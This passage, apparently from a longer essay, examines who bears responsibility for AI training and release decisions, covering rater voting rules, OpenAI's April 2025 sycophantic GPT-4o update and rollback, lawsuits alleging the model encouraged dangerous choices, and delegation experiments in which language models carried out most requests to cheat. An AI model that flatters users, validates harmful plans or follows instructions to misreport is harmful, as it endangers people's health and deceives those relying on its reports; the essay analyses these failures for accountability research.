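| An answer that meets all three criteria | 72% | 52% |
| An answer that fails one criterion | 8.3% | 4.5% |

Counting by criterion accepts many more good answers, but also nearly twice as many bad ones. A developer might reasonably use it for recipes but not for medicine. Whoever makes that choice can't use the raters' excuses, because she knows how the votes combine and can compare the alternatives before anyone votes.

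The reply therefore works if one person had the authority to choose the rule, could have foreseen its effects and had a reasonable alternative. That person is then responsible for the kinds of error the rule makes more likely, but not for every mistake behind a particular label. If Ana and Chloe rated an answer as safe without reading it, they are still to blame for that.

Her fault may also seem too small for the harm that follows. *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey by Da Silva (2024), gives the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as a possible example. Individuals were responsible, but their combined responsibility seems too small for the damage. Holding the company responsible as well could make up the difference.

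The dilemma can return if a committee chose the rule. Suppose three managers will adopt a rule only if it is cheap, reliable and easy to explain. Each thinks it fails on a different point, but when they vote on each point separately, all three pass by two votes to one, and the committee adopts a rule that none of them wanted. By Naumov and Tao's test, no manager is responsible unless someone could have settled the matter alone. Blaming an earlier committee that designed this procedure would only move the problem back a step.

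On Braham and van Hees's account, the managers have less of an excuse than the raters. They know how their votes will count, they can talk to each other, and they are deciding what the company should do rather than reporting facts. They could reasonably vote against the whole proposal, so they are responsible if they don't. A manager who did all she could to stop the rule is not responsible for it, but outsiders can identify her only if someone recorded the votes.

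Sometimes nobody consciously chose the rule, because an engineer kept a software package's default setting or copied the rule from an earlier project. Thompson suggests asking who had the knowledge and power to change the rule. An engineer who only ran the code may have had neither, but the head of the team probably had both, especially if someone had told her about answers that passed against every rater's wishes.

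Giving every manager a veto would solve part of the problem, since anyone who approved a bad rule could have stopped it, as with Meta's departments. But if replacing the rule also requires unanimous consent, no manager can guarantee that a bad rule will be replaced. By Naumov and Tao's test, nobody would then be responsible for keeping it, not even a manager who vetoed the replacement. Under Braham and van Hees's conditions, that manager would be responsible, which is more sensible, because her veto was a cause of the rule staying in place and she could have consented to the change. A company can avoid having to choose between these tests by letting one named person set and change the rule after hearing from the others, although whether it makes mistakes will then depend more on that person's judgment.

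## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user ratings and the decision to release

In April 2025 OpenAI changed how it trained GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and released a version that flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. Staff had turned users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers into a reward for training, and someone had approved the release although some testers had doubts. OpenAI later explained what had gone wrong but did not say who had made the decisions.

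OpenAI published its explanation in two posts, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April 2025 and the much longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. A sycophantic model may exploit its raters' quirks instead of giving better answers.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear to them that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

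According to OpenAI's May account, the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. The company acknowledged that this could affect people's mental health or make them too dependent on the chatbot.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed the use of newer data and the memory feature, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The clicks probably added to the flattery because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

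OpenAI called this an early assessment and reached it within a week. It did not describe an experiment that removed only the new reward, so the clicks are a likely but unproven cause. OpenAI's two accounts also differ. In April, it presented thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of how it taught its models, and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In May, it described the reward based on clicks as an addition. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the clicks in some other way, but readers can't tell exactly what was new.

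### How a new reward can change the winner

Adding a reward can weaken an existing one even if nobody touches the old one. Take two answers about the blood-pressure tablets again: A reassures the user, and B sends her to her doctor. Engineers score each answer with

R = P + kU,

where P is the main reward, U is the share of users who would click thumbs up, and k is the weight the engineers give to the clicks. The numbers are invented.

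| | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reward, P | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |
| Share of thumbs up, U | 0.90 | 0.70 | A |
| Total if k = 0.25 | 0.825 | 0.875 | B |
| Total if k = 0.75 | 1.275 | 1.225 | A |

The two answers tie when k is 0.5. Above that, training favours the answer that leaves out the doctor. The users' clicks haven't changed and B still has the higher main reward, so the engineers' choice of k alone determines which answer wins.

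Testing each change separately can miss this. B starts with a lead of 0.10. If k is 0.3, the clicks reduce the lead by 0.06 and B still wins. Suppose a change to memory also reduces it by 0.06. B would survive either change alone, but if their effects add up, A wins by 0.02. OpenAI normally tests many small adjustments independently, combines them into one model and then evaluates the result. Only that final evaluation can reveal a problem caused by the combination, and only if it includes a test for that problem.

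A user can give a reassuring answer a thumbs-up seconds after reading it, but may not discover for weeks that it was bad advice. OpenAI defended these ratings by saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is a good reason to investigate the answers people dislike, but a thumbs-up doesn't establish that an answer was right. Some users will also give an answer a thumbs-down because it corrects them.

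### What users, engineers and decision-makers contributed

Users who rated ChatGPT's answers were showing what had pleased them, which does not make them responsible for what OpenAI built with their ratings. One person may have rewarded a joke, and another an answer that took her side in a quarrel. OpenAI had not asked them whether it should make its model more agreeable. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so one user's rating, like a single rater's label, made almost no difference.

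The engineers who chose the rewards had a much larger influence. OpenAI wrote that the set of rewards and their relative weights shape a model's behaviour, and that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so they can't claim that nobody could have foreseen the problem. An engineer who tested the user ratings alone and saw an improvement still has a reasonable excuse, because she may not have known what her colleagues would add. Whoever approved the combination without a test for flattery has a weaker excuse. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the company had no specific check for it before release.

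The people who approved the release had several kinds of evidence.

| Check | Result | Could it have caught the flattery? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good | Only if they were broad and deep enough, and OpenAI later said they were not |
| A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users | Users seemed to like it | Hardly, because flattery can raise approval |
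| Experts who try the model by hand | Some felt its behaviour was slightly off | Yes, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the model because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The decision is easier to understand given what the company knew at the time. The testers' doubts were vague, and some testers were more worried about tone and style than about flattery. A company that stopped a release whenever someone felt uneasy would release very little. Overruling users about a model's personality can also look arrogant, especially if the objection reflects only the taste of a few employees.

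But the users' approval was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it had just trained the model to earn such clicks. A good result could mean that the model was better, or only that it had learned to earn more clicks. The testers, experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well, offered a more independent check. In Coyne's terms, their role was to extend the company's own judgment. OpenAI let the approval of a small group of users outweigh their judgment. Waiting would probably have done little harm, since the company expected the update to be fairly subtle.

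OpenAI wrote that users' feedback is critical to its decisions, but that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". It thereby avoided what Coyne calls misattribution. It could have blamed users' clicks and said that it had simply given people what they asked for.

OpenAI's account says "we" without specifying whether senior executives or a product team approved the release. If a product team did, its superiors may still be responsible for the process. OpenAI's safety checks could block a release, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company used its tests for problems such as deception more to track progress than to block a launch. Testers could report flattery, but the process did not require anyone to act on their reports.

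### How far OpenAI accounted for itself

Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called OpenAI's April account "relatively thin". He was delighted with the longer one and, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), compared it to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a system fails. The comparison is apt because OpenAI gave the sequence of events, described its tests, disclosed the testers' doubts and admitted it had made the wrong choice. Few of these facts made the company look good, and outsiders could hardly have discovered the testers' doubts on their own.

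Postmortems often leave out names so that staff will report mistakes without fear. That is a good reason to withhold the name of an engineer who chose a bad weight, particularly when the public is angry, but a poor reason to conceal which position has the authority to release a model to hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI signed its May account only as "OpenAI". It could have said that its head of product, for example, made release decisions, without inviting anyone to harass a junior employee.

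The account also left out information that would have let others judge the decision: the weight of the new reward, how many testers objected, what they wrote, and how much more the model flattered people than its predecessor did. Publishing the account did not make OpenAI answerable to a forum in Bovens's sense, because the company chose which questions to address. OpenAI also reported no consequences for anyone involved.

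Its promises are more useful, because outsiders can hold the company to some of them.

| What OpenAI promised | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| To block releases over behaviour such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good | Very little, unless OpenAI discloses the releases it stops |
| To include tests for sycophancy in the release process | The results, if OpenAI publishes them; anyone can also test the finished model |
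| To let volunteers try some versions early | Volunteers know that they took part, but not how much their comments counted |
| To announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Whether the release notes match what users notice |

OpenAI's promise to block releases matters most and is the hardest to verify. It also doesn't specify who may block a release. If testers can only advise, and the people who approved the April update weigh that advice against strong results from users, they may repeat the mistake. A stronger rule would require them to record the testers' objections and their reasons for overruling them.

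### Whether the flattery stopped

Restoring the previous version ended the April episode but did not show that GPT-4o had stopped flattering people. OpenAI called the older version more balanced but published no comparison. It planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but did not promise to stop training on their reactions. The new weighting should help when bad advice soon causes trouble, but may not when someone is content for months with a chatbot that agrees with everything she believes.

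Much of the later evidence comes from lawsuits. Fortune (2025) reports that seven suits filed in November 2025 accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". On 14 October 2026, eight states filed separate suits with many identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states treat sycophancy in some of OpenAI's models as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged. These are accusations by parties trying to win their cases, and they do not measure how often any model flatters users.

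One case resembles the invented question about blood-pressure tablets. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking her medication. Her parents allege that GPT-4o planned the withdrawal, encouraged her to keep it from her doctors and praised her for refusing a blood test. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* adds that the New York Times reviewed her conversations and found that she had expressed concern at least 158 times. According to the lawsuit and media reports, the model sometimes reassured her instead of telling her to get medical help at once.

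If this is accurate, GPT-4o could still go along with a dangerous plan nine months after the rollback. The model may have given bad medical advice for reasons unrelated to flattery, and one person's conversations can't establish how common the problem was. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said its newer models are better at recognising situations that may need urgent attention. That is the company's own assessment, and a model that recognises emergencies well could still flatter people about their business plans. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, the day after Wan is thought to have died.

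A controlled comparison would be more informative. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one with a reward for users' approval and one without, and ask both for advice on plans with a serious flaw. People other than the user would then judge whether each copy pointed out the flaw. Repeating the test with larger and smaller rewards for approval would show how large the reward can be before the model starts to flatter users.

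### Lawsuits against Sam Altman

Several plaintiffs want to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally responsible for ChatGPT's behavior. *Raine v. OpenAI* was the first suit of its kind against the company. Matthew and Maria Raine filed it on 26 August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* page on the case lists claims of defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and unfair competition against OpenAI and Altman.

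In February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge combined the management of *Raine* and 11 other cases (*Order Re*, 2026). Altman and OpenAI supported the plaintiffs who had asked for this, while the Raines opposed it. The order paused the cases until the courts assigned a trial judge. By December, 33 coordinated suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) in The San Francisco Focal, a small local outlet. The families were still waiting to learn whether the company could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day.

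| Suit | Individuals sued | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Raine*, August 2025 | Altman | One of the coordinated cases in San Francisco |
| Estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, December 2025 | Altman, some employees and investors | A federal judge let it proceed in April 2026 |
| State of Florida, June 2026 | Altman | In state court |
| Parents of Bowen Wan, October 2026 | Altman | No ruling yet on the allegations |

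Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) reports that Altman and the other defendants must defend the federal case. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains that the judge decided only that it differed enough from a related state case for both to continue, and did not find that anyone had done wrong. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* points out that coordinating cases doesn't address their merits either.

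The deaths in these cases also fell outside the period when the April update was in use. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, according to Edelson PC (2026), his parents' law firm, so the update, which OpenAI released 13 days later, can't have contributed to his death. The deaths in the Soelberg case happened in August, after the rollback. A court could therefore find against OpenAI in these cases without deciding who was at fault for the April update.

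By 2 May 2025 OpenAI had publicly acknowledged that flattery could endanger users' mental health, so it would struggle to plead ignorance of the risk if harm followed. The Raines can't rely on that statement in the same way and would need evidence of earlier warnings.

The claims against Altman will probably face the same test of personal participation as those against Mark Zuckerberg. The Florida Attorney General alleges that Altman "personally directed the design, development, safety policies, and deployment of ChatGPT". The wording fits that test, but similarly general claims failed against Zuckerberg. A message in which Altman overruled safety staff would be much stronger evidence. In an earlier suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a court refused to dismiss the claims against its two founders. Tech Justice Law Project, which represented the plaintiffs, describes the founders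 as personally involved in the product. That case settled before the court reached the merits.

Other plaintiffs accuse executives below the chief executive. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) covers suits by victims of a mass shooting in Canada and their families. They allege that officials responsible for public relations, including the chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, overrode the safety team's recommendation to report the attacker's account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes this description of its decision-making. If the plaintiffs can prove the allegation, it would be clear who gave the advice and who overruled it, which is not clear from OpenAI's account of the April update.

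Much of the litigation may depend on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, in which case the stricter rules of product liability would not apply. Under those rules, a company can be liable for a defective product even if the victim can't prove that anyone was careless. A family could then win damages without learning who set a weight or approved a release. Compensation would be easier to obtain, but the court would have less reason to find out who made the decision.

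Some plaintiffs are trying to identify the employees involved. Tech Justice Law Project's *Winters Complaint* (2026) names Altman and "John Doe Employees 1-10", placeholders for people the plaintiff can't yet identify. OpenAI's internal documents may eventually reveal their names.

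## Delegation experiments: how much blame a decision-maker sheds

A leader who left the decision to OpenAI's employees may escape much of the blame, even if the plaintiffs learn the employees' names. Economists have studied this effect in games where one player, called the principal, can either take money from others or let someone else decide whether to take it.

When someone else acts for a principal, she might feel less responsible, and other people might blame her less. Neither would show that she is less responsible, because responsibility depends on what she did, what she knew and what she could have avoided. Most of the experiments measure blame by counting the money other players take from her. They provide less evidence about her feelings, which researchers usually infer from her choices.

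### Hiring someone who shares less

In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money between herself and a recipient who has no say. Many people give some of it away. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) let principals repeatedly either divide the money themselves or hire an agent to do it. In three experiments, recipients got significantly less, and in many cases close to nothing, when agents divided the money.

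*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* notes in its review of earlier work that principals tended to pick the agents who gave away the least. A principal could therefore get a selfish result without asking for one, much as a developer can get hasty labels by renewing its fastest vendor's contract.

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, summarise the usual explanation, which is that the principal feels less responsible because she didn't divide the money, and the agent feels he is only carrying out orders. The choices fit this explanation but don't prove that either of them felt that way.

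Delegating also helps in bargaining. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, which leaves both with nothing. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic delegation*, found that proposers got a larger share when a delegate made the offer, whether they chose to use one or had to. The other player may have blamed the proposer less, or may have accepted out of consideration for the delegate, who could lose his payment if the offer was rejected.

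### Who pays for an unfair choice

Bartling and Fischbacher measured blame more directly. In their main experiment, 144 students in Zurich played in groups of four. One player, the principal, could give everyone 5 points each, or give 9 each to herself and a second player, the delegate, and 1 each to the two recipients. She could also let the delegate choose between these splits. One recipient, picked at random, could then spend 1 point to take up to 7 points from the other players. Each point was worth about $2.40.

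The researchers also ran three variations. In one, the principal could delegate only to a die with a known 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. In another, she couldn't choose the unfair split herself. In the third, people played ten rounds and changed groups each time.

| Version | Who chose the unfair split | Points taken from the principal | Points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|---|
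| Main | Principal | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Main | Delegate | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Die | Principal | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| Die | Die | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| Principal can't be unfair herself | Delegate | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| Ten rounds | Principal | 3.43 | 0.50 |
| Ten rounds | Delegate | 0.86 | 3.09 |

In the main version, delegating cut the principal's punishment for an unfair split by more than two thirds, and the delegate received most of the punishment. Delegating also raised the principal's expected earnings. Four in ten delegates chose the unfair split, so a principal who delegated could expect 0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24) = 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 from choosing the fair split herself and 4.73 from choosing the unfair one.

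Many principals seem to have anticipated this. When recipients could punish, 56% of principals delegated, compared with 17% when recipients couldn't. In the ten-round version, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, and recipients didn't become harsher towards principals who delegated.

Some of this leniency may be fair, since a principal who delegates leaves open the chance of a fair result. But the die was as likely to be unfair as the human delegates, and recipients took 2.98 points from a principal who had relied on the die and 1.31 from one who had relied on a person. The difference suggests that it also helps a principal to have someone else whom people can blame. Luck mattered too, since recipients took only 0.24 points from the principal if the delegate happened to choose the fair split, although she had done the same thing.

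Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, objects that games about unequal splits measure blameworthy behaviour only indirectly. A recipient might take points because he dislikes having less than others, without blaming anyone. This dislike doesn't explain whom the recipients chose to punish. The principal and the second player each had 9 points after an unfair split, but the recipients took far more from whichever of them had chosen it.

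### A formula for sharing the blame

Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility that predicted punishment better than theories based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions. It gives each player a share of the blame according to how much her move raised the probability of the unfair split. Let π be that probability before anyone moves, and β the probability once the principal has delegated. If the delegate then chooses the unfair split and β is larger than π, the shares are

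principal: (β − π) / (1 − π), delegate: (1 − β) / (1 − π).

In the main experiment, 14 of 36 groups had the unfair split, so π was about 39%, and β was 40%. By this formula, the principal bears only about 2% of the responsibility and the delegate 98%. But about a quarter of the points that recipients deducted came from the principal. The formula depends on what the person assigning the blame believes, and the recipients may have expected different behaviour from the other players, which would change the result.

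The measure may help to predict blame, but it's a poor guide to actual responsibility. Delegating raised the risk so little because the starting probability already reflected the choices of other principals, 56% of whom also delegated and 17% of whom chose the unfair split themselves. By the same reasoning, a developer could excuse a careless release on the grounds that most of its competitors are equally careless. Under Naumov and Tao's test, however, the principal is responsible for the unfair result because, like the dean who hands a proposal to her committee, she could have guaranteed the fair one herself.

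### Intermediaries with no power to prevent the harm

The delegates in Zurich could have chosen the fair split, but Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, found that even a completely passive intermediary reduces punishment. In his main game, the principal could divide $10 with a recipient or sell the right to divide it to an intermediary, who had no say in the sale. A fourth player could then reduce the principal's earnings at no cost to himself.

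The web appendix to Coffman's paper gives the averages for 64 participants, who each played every role. If the principal kept the $10, the fourth player took $5.22 from her. If she sold the game for $10, which left the intermediary nothing to share, the fourth player took $4.30. Either way, the principal got $10 and the recipient got nothing. At $9 the difference was smaller ($4.00 against $3.59), and at $7 it disappeared.

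The 46 participants who expected a sale to make the split less equal also punished sellers less, which suggests that the lighter punishment was not simply a response to the principal doing the intermediary a favour by selling him the game. Coffman then tried a version without the word "sell", in case the word had made the arrangement look like an ordinary business deal. Among the 24 participants in that version, using an intermediary reduced the average punishment from $7.67 to $6.38 when the principal got the full $10, but made no difference when the principal got $8 or less.

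In *Shifting the Blame when Delegating to a Powerless Intermediary*, a chapter of her doctoral thesis, Oexl tested a form of delegation that ruled out a fair result. The 236 participants, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, were in groups of four, and each group divided $20. The principal could give everyone $5, or give herself and the intermediary $9 each, one recipient $2 and the other nothing. If the principal delegated, the intermediary could decide only which recipient got the $2. In a second version, the intermediary just pressed a button that made a computer choose the recipient at random.

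In both versions, recipients punished principals less for delegating than for choosing an unfair split directly. Delegating made an unfair split certain, so a remaining chance of fairness can't explain the lighter punishment. Recipients punished the intermediary more after delegation only if he had chosen who got the $2, even though this small choice couldn't prevent an unfair split.

A rater can be in a similar position if both answers on her screen are harmful. She can decide which answer the model learns from, but not whether the developer uses the pair. People who hear that she "preferred" a harmful answer may blame her for more than she decided. The intermediaries in Santa Barbara underestimated how much they would be blamed, so raters and vendors may too.

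In Oexl's experiment, about as many principals openly chose an unfair split as delegated the decision. Those who expected delegation to protect them weren't significantly more likely to delegate. Oexl suggests that handing someone else the harmful task may feel wrong.

### When delegation protects nobody

Delegation doesn't always shift blame. In another of Coffman's games, where players took money rather than dividing it, the punishment for getting $10 was $3.67 with a third party and $4.08 without one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. He also found that an intermediary can reduce rewards for generosity, so a leader who delegates a good deed may lose some of the credit.

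Delegating can even backfire. In *Shifting Blame?*, Garofalo and Rott let either the decision-maker or a spokesperson tell recipients how much money they would get. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both people more often and more heavily if the spokesperson announced an unfair split. The paper's published version attributes this to how spokespersons delivered the news. They were more likely than decision-makers to express regret instead of explaining why the decision was necessary, and recipients seem to have taken this as an attempt to shift blame.

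In this experiment the decision-maker delegated only the announcement, so the recipients knew who had made the choice. That may be why delegating no longer protected the decision-maker from blame. If so, a developer that blames its raters will be more convincing to people who don't know who wrote the guidelines. OpenAI may have avoided a similar reaction by writing that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback, rather than apologising for what users had clicked.

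Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) found in *The Lure of Authority* that participants often kept authority even though delegating was in their material interest. A company can't assume that a leader who delegates is trying to avoid blame, or that one who makes every decision herself is acting responsibly.

### Asking a machine to cheat

When the delegate is a machine, the principal can choose how precisely to instruct it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested how this choice affects honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned a cent for each point they reported, so reporting ten sixes earned 60 cents. Some made the reports themselves, while others had to let a simple computer program report for them.

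The first experiment had 597 participants. One group told the program exactly which number to report for each roll. A second group trained it by choosing one of three sets of example reports: honest, partly dishonest or always six. A third group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who did were almost the same.

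| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| Through exact rules | About 75% |
| Through a choice of example reports | About 50% |
| Through a goal on a dial | About 15% |

The last figure may partly reflect carelessness. Only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest, so someone who set the dial at random would have picked it about 14% of the time. The researchers found the same pattern with different labels on the dial and when they compared the reported numbers, but careless settings would have raised those numbers too. The fall from 95% to 75%, which the researchers hadn't expected, is harder to attribute to carelessness, because these people had to enter each false number themselves.

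The researchers had expected more people to delegate when the method was vaguer, but about half of the participants in the second experiment delegated regardless of which method they were offered. The researchers also asked about moral emotions and found no clear pattern. People seem to have taken advantage of a vague instruction once they had it, but there is little sign that they sought one out.

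In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for language models. About a quarter asked for some cheating, by their own description, and they didn't ask for significantly more of it from machines than from humans. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. About half of the human agents refused, although the researchers paid them for following instructions.

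A fourth experiment replaced the dice with earnings that participants had to declare for a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. Participants asked machines to declare 83% of their income and human agents to declare 85%. The models complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing. Across the dice and tax tasks, human agents complied with roughly 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating.

Warnings reduced the models' cheating but usually didn't stop it. The most effective warning banned the specific misreport and came at the end of the user's instructions. In the die-roll task, the three models other than GPT-4 still cheated more often than not under every other warning. Newer models may behave differently.

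If the general pattern holds, replacing raters with an AI judge removes people who might have refused. A contractor who has to accept romantic conversations with children can object, even at the risk of her job, whereas an AI judge that applies the same criterion to every answer may never do so.

### Why a vague instruction protects the person who gives it

A principal who writes "report a six whenever you see a one" has to put the lie into words. If she turns a dial towards profit instead, she gets much the same result without stating a false number. Köbis and colleagues argue that this makes cheating morally easier, because she needn't see herself, or be seen by others, as someone who asked for dishonesty. Their results fit this explanation, but the researchers measured what people requested, not how much others would blame them.

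In a company, a vague instruction can also protect the person who gives it. Suppose a manager wants a medical chatbot to sound less preachy. She could tell the guideline writer to have raters mark down answers that send healthy-sounding users to a doctor. A colleague who read that instruction would ask about users with high blood pressure, who can feel healthy. If she asks only for "a warmer tone", the guideline writer turns that into a rule and the raters apply it to particular answers. Each of them adds details that she can say she never intended.

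It also leaves less evidence of specific direction, which the plaintiffs lacked against Mark Zuckerberg, because someone who asks for a warmer tone hasn't specifically told anyone to omit medical advice.

But managers often have legitimate reasons to give vague instructions. No manager can foresee every question a user might ask, and raters need discretion because detailed rules fail in unusual cases. In the die-roll task, unlike most work, the only way to "maximize profit" was to lie, because the rolls could not be changed. A company can make a chatbot warmer in many honest ways. The manager's instruction therefore protects her from blame better than the dial protected the participants, and she is also more likely to deserve that protection.

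What she does next is better evidence of her intentions. If she sees a sample of the new answers, notices that they no longer mention doctors and leaves the instruction unchanged, she can no longer use its vagueness as an excuse. If she arranges never to see a sample, she is choosing not to know how the answers have changed.

### "I was acting for the group"

Leaders often defend a decision by saying it wasn't really theirs. Suppose a head of product approves a guideline that tells raters to mark down needless warnings. Her staff drafted it, a panel of users supported it, and a committee she chairs voted for it. A patient then stops taking her tablets and has a stroke.

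The head of product can say that she had a duty to the people she represented, and that she wouldn't have been representing them if she had overruled them whenever she privately disagreed. She can add that she had no medical training, couldn't read a million labels, and had good reason to trust the specialists who did the work. She can also say that the committee decided together, so treating the guideline as hers alone would be both false and unfair.

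A leader can also point out that people blame decision-makers for things they didn't cause. In an experiment in *Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013), an agent chose between a safe payment and a lottery on someone else's behalf. That person then decided how much to give the agent, and blamed the agent for how the lottery turned out, whichever option the agent had chosen. She may reasonably want to share a hard decision if the public will blame her for bad luck.

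The head of product's duty to the group is the strongest part of her defence when a decision affects only the group's members. The patient didn't belong to the committee or the panel, and neither could give her permission to expose someone else to danger. The agents in Hamman and colleagues' experiments could also say they were acting for others, and their recipients ended up with close to nothing. The principals could say they hadn't divided the money and the agents could say it wasn't theirs, so accepting both excuses would leave nobody accountable to the recipients.

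Those agents may have been sincere, and the experiment didn't test a real duty to represent anyone. A better test would compare representatives whose group had told them what it wanted with those who had to guess. If both treated outsiders equally badly, the group's wishes would explain little of that treatment.

Whether the head of product's limited knowledge excuses her depends on how it came about. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, let participants leave the link between their choices and the results uncertain. They concluded that some of the generosity people show in such games reflects an "illusory preference for fairness", since people could use the uncertainty to behave selfishly. The head of product has a good excuse if she asked whether the rule was safe for medical questions and the specialists wrongly said yes, but a poor one if she preferred not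 to ask.

The argument from joint decisions is the hardest to judge because people have good and bad reasons for deciding together. El Zein, Bahrami and Hertwig (2019), in *Shared responsibility in collective decisions*, argue that researchers have focused on whether groups decide more accurately and neglected people's wish to reduce the burden of individual responsibility. Deciding with others shields them from regret, punishment and stress. A committee can therefore both improve a decision and protect its members, who may not know which they wanted more.

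A procedure can similarly protect a decision-maker without any committee. In *Competitive Pricing Reduces Wasteful Counterproductive Behaviors* (Bartling, Grieder and Zehnder, 2017), a powerful buyer traded with one of two sellers. Sellers punished low prices significantly less when an auction set them than when the buyer dictated the same terms, even though the buyer had chosen to hold the auction. A developer that lets raters settle a disputed answer by vote may likewise receive less blame for the result, even if it chose the raters and the voting rule.

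These experiments show that the head of product would probably feel less to blame, and be blamed less by others, for the same decision if other people had taken part in it. Her clear conscience and the lack of public anger are therefore weak evidence that she did nothing wrong. But the experiments don't show that she is guilty. Her actual responsibility depends on whether she could have stopped the guideline, what the specialists had told her, and how she voted, and the experiments leave out these details. She could test the defence by asking herself whether she would have approved the guideline alone and under her own name.

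### From a few dollars to an AI company

The players in these games were strangers who could win or lose a few cents or dollars. Most played only once, and even in the ten-round version in Zurich they changed groups after every round, so nobody could build a reputation. The head of an AI company deals with the same board, journalists and regulators for years. They may remember that she always has someone else to blame, or they may get used to it.

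Every recipient in the Zurich game also knew what each player could have done, including that the principal could have chosen the fair split. A patient who gets bad advice from a chatbot doesn't know who wrote the guidelines, who rated the answer or whether anyone objected. Delegation might protect leaders more here because outsiders can't see it, or it might barely protect them because outsiders blame the company whose name is on the product.

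Delegating to machines can make people behave worse, but it can also make them more cooperative when a group has to avoid a shared loss, as the title of *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* indicates. Köbis and colleagues used tasks that involved no cooperation between players, and they list collusion and cultural differences as questions for later research.

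None of these experiments tested how people blame AI developers. Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by showing people the same harmful answer about blood-pressure tablets and varying only its history: the company's own staff had written the rule behind it, paid raters had voted for it, or a representative panel of the public had. Participants would say how much they blamed each party and divide a sum in compensation between them. Half of them would also learn that the company had chosen the raters or the panel, written their instructions and kept the power to overrule them. If those participants blamed the company much more than the others did, delegation would have protected it because people didn't know how much control it had kept.

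## The UK Senior Managers Regime: naming the person who answers

Leaders can shift blame more easily when nobody knows in advance who is in charge of what. British financial regulators try to prevent this by making banks, insurers and investment firms write down which senior person answers for each part of the business. If that part fails, the regulators can ask whether the person took reasonable steps to prevent the failure.

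### Two excuses from the banking crisis

Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards in July 2012, after banks had rigged LIBOR, an important interest rate. The commission's final report (2013) concluded that top bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or by hiding behind collective decisions. It called the second excuse "the Murder on the Orient Express defence" (quoted in New Statesman's *Five questions answered*, 2013), after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects took part in the killing.

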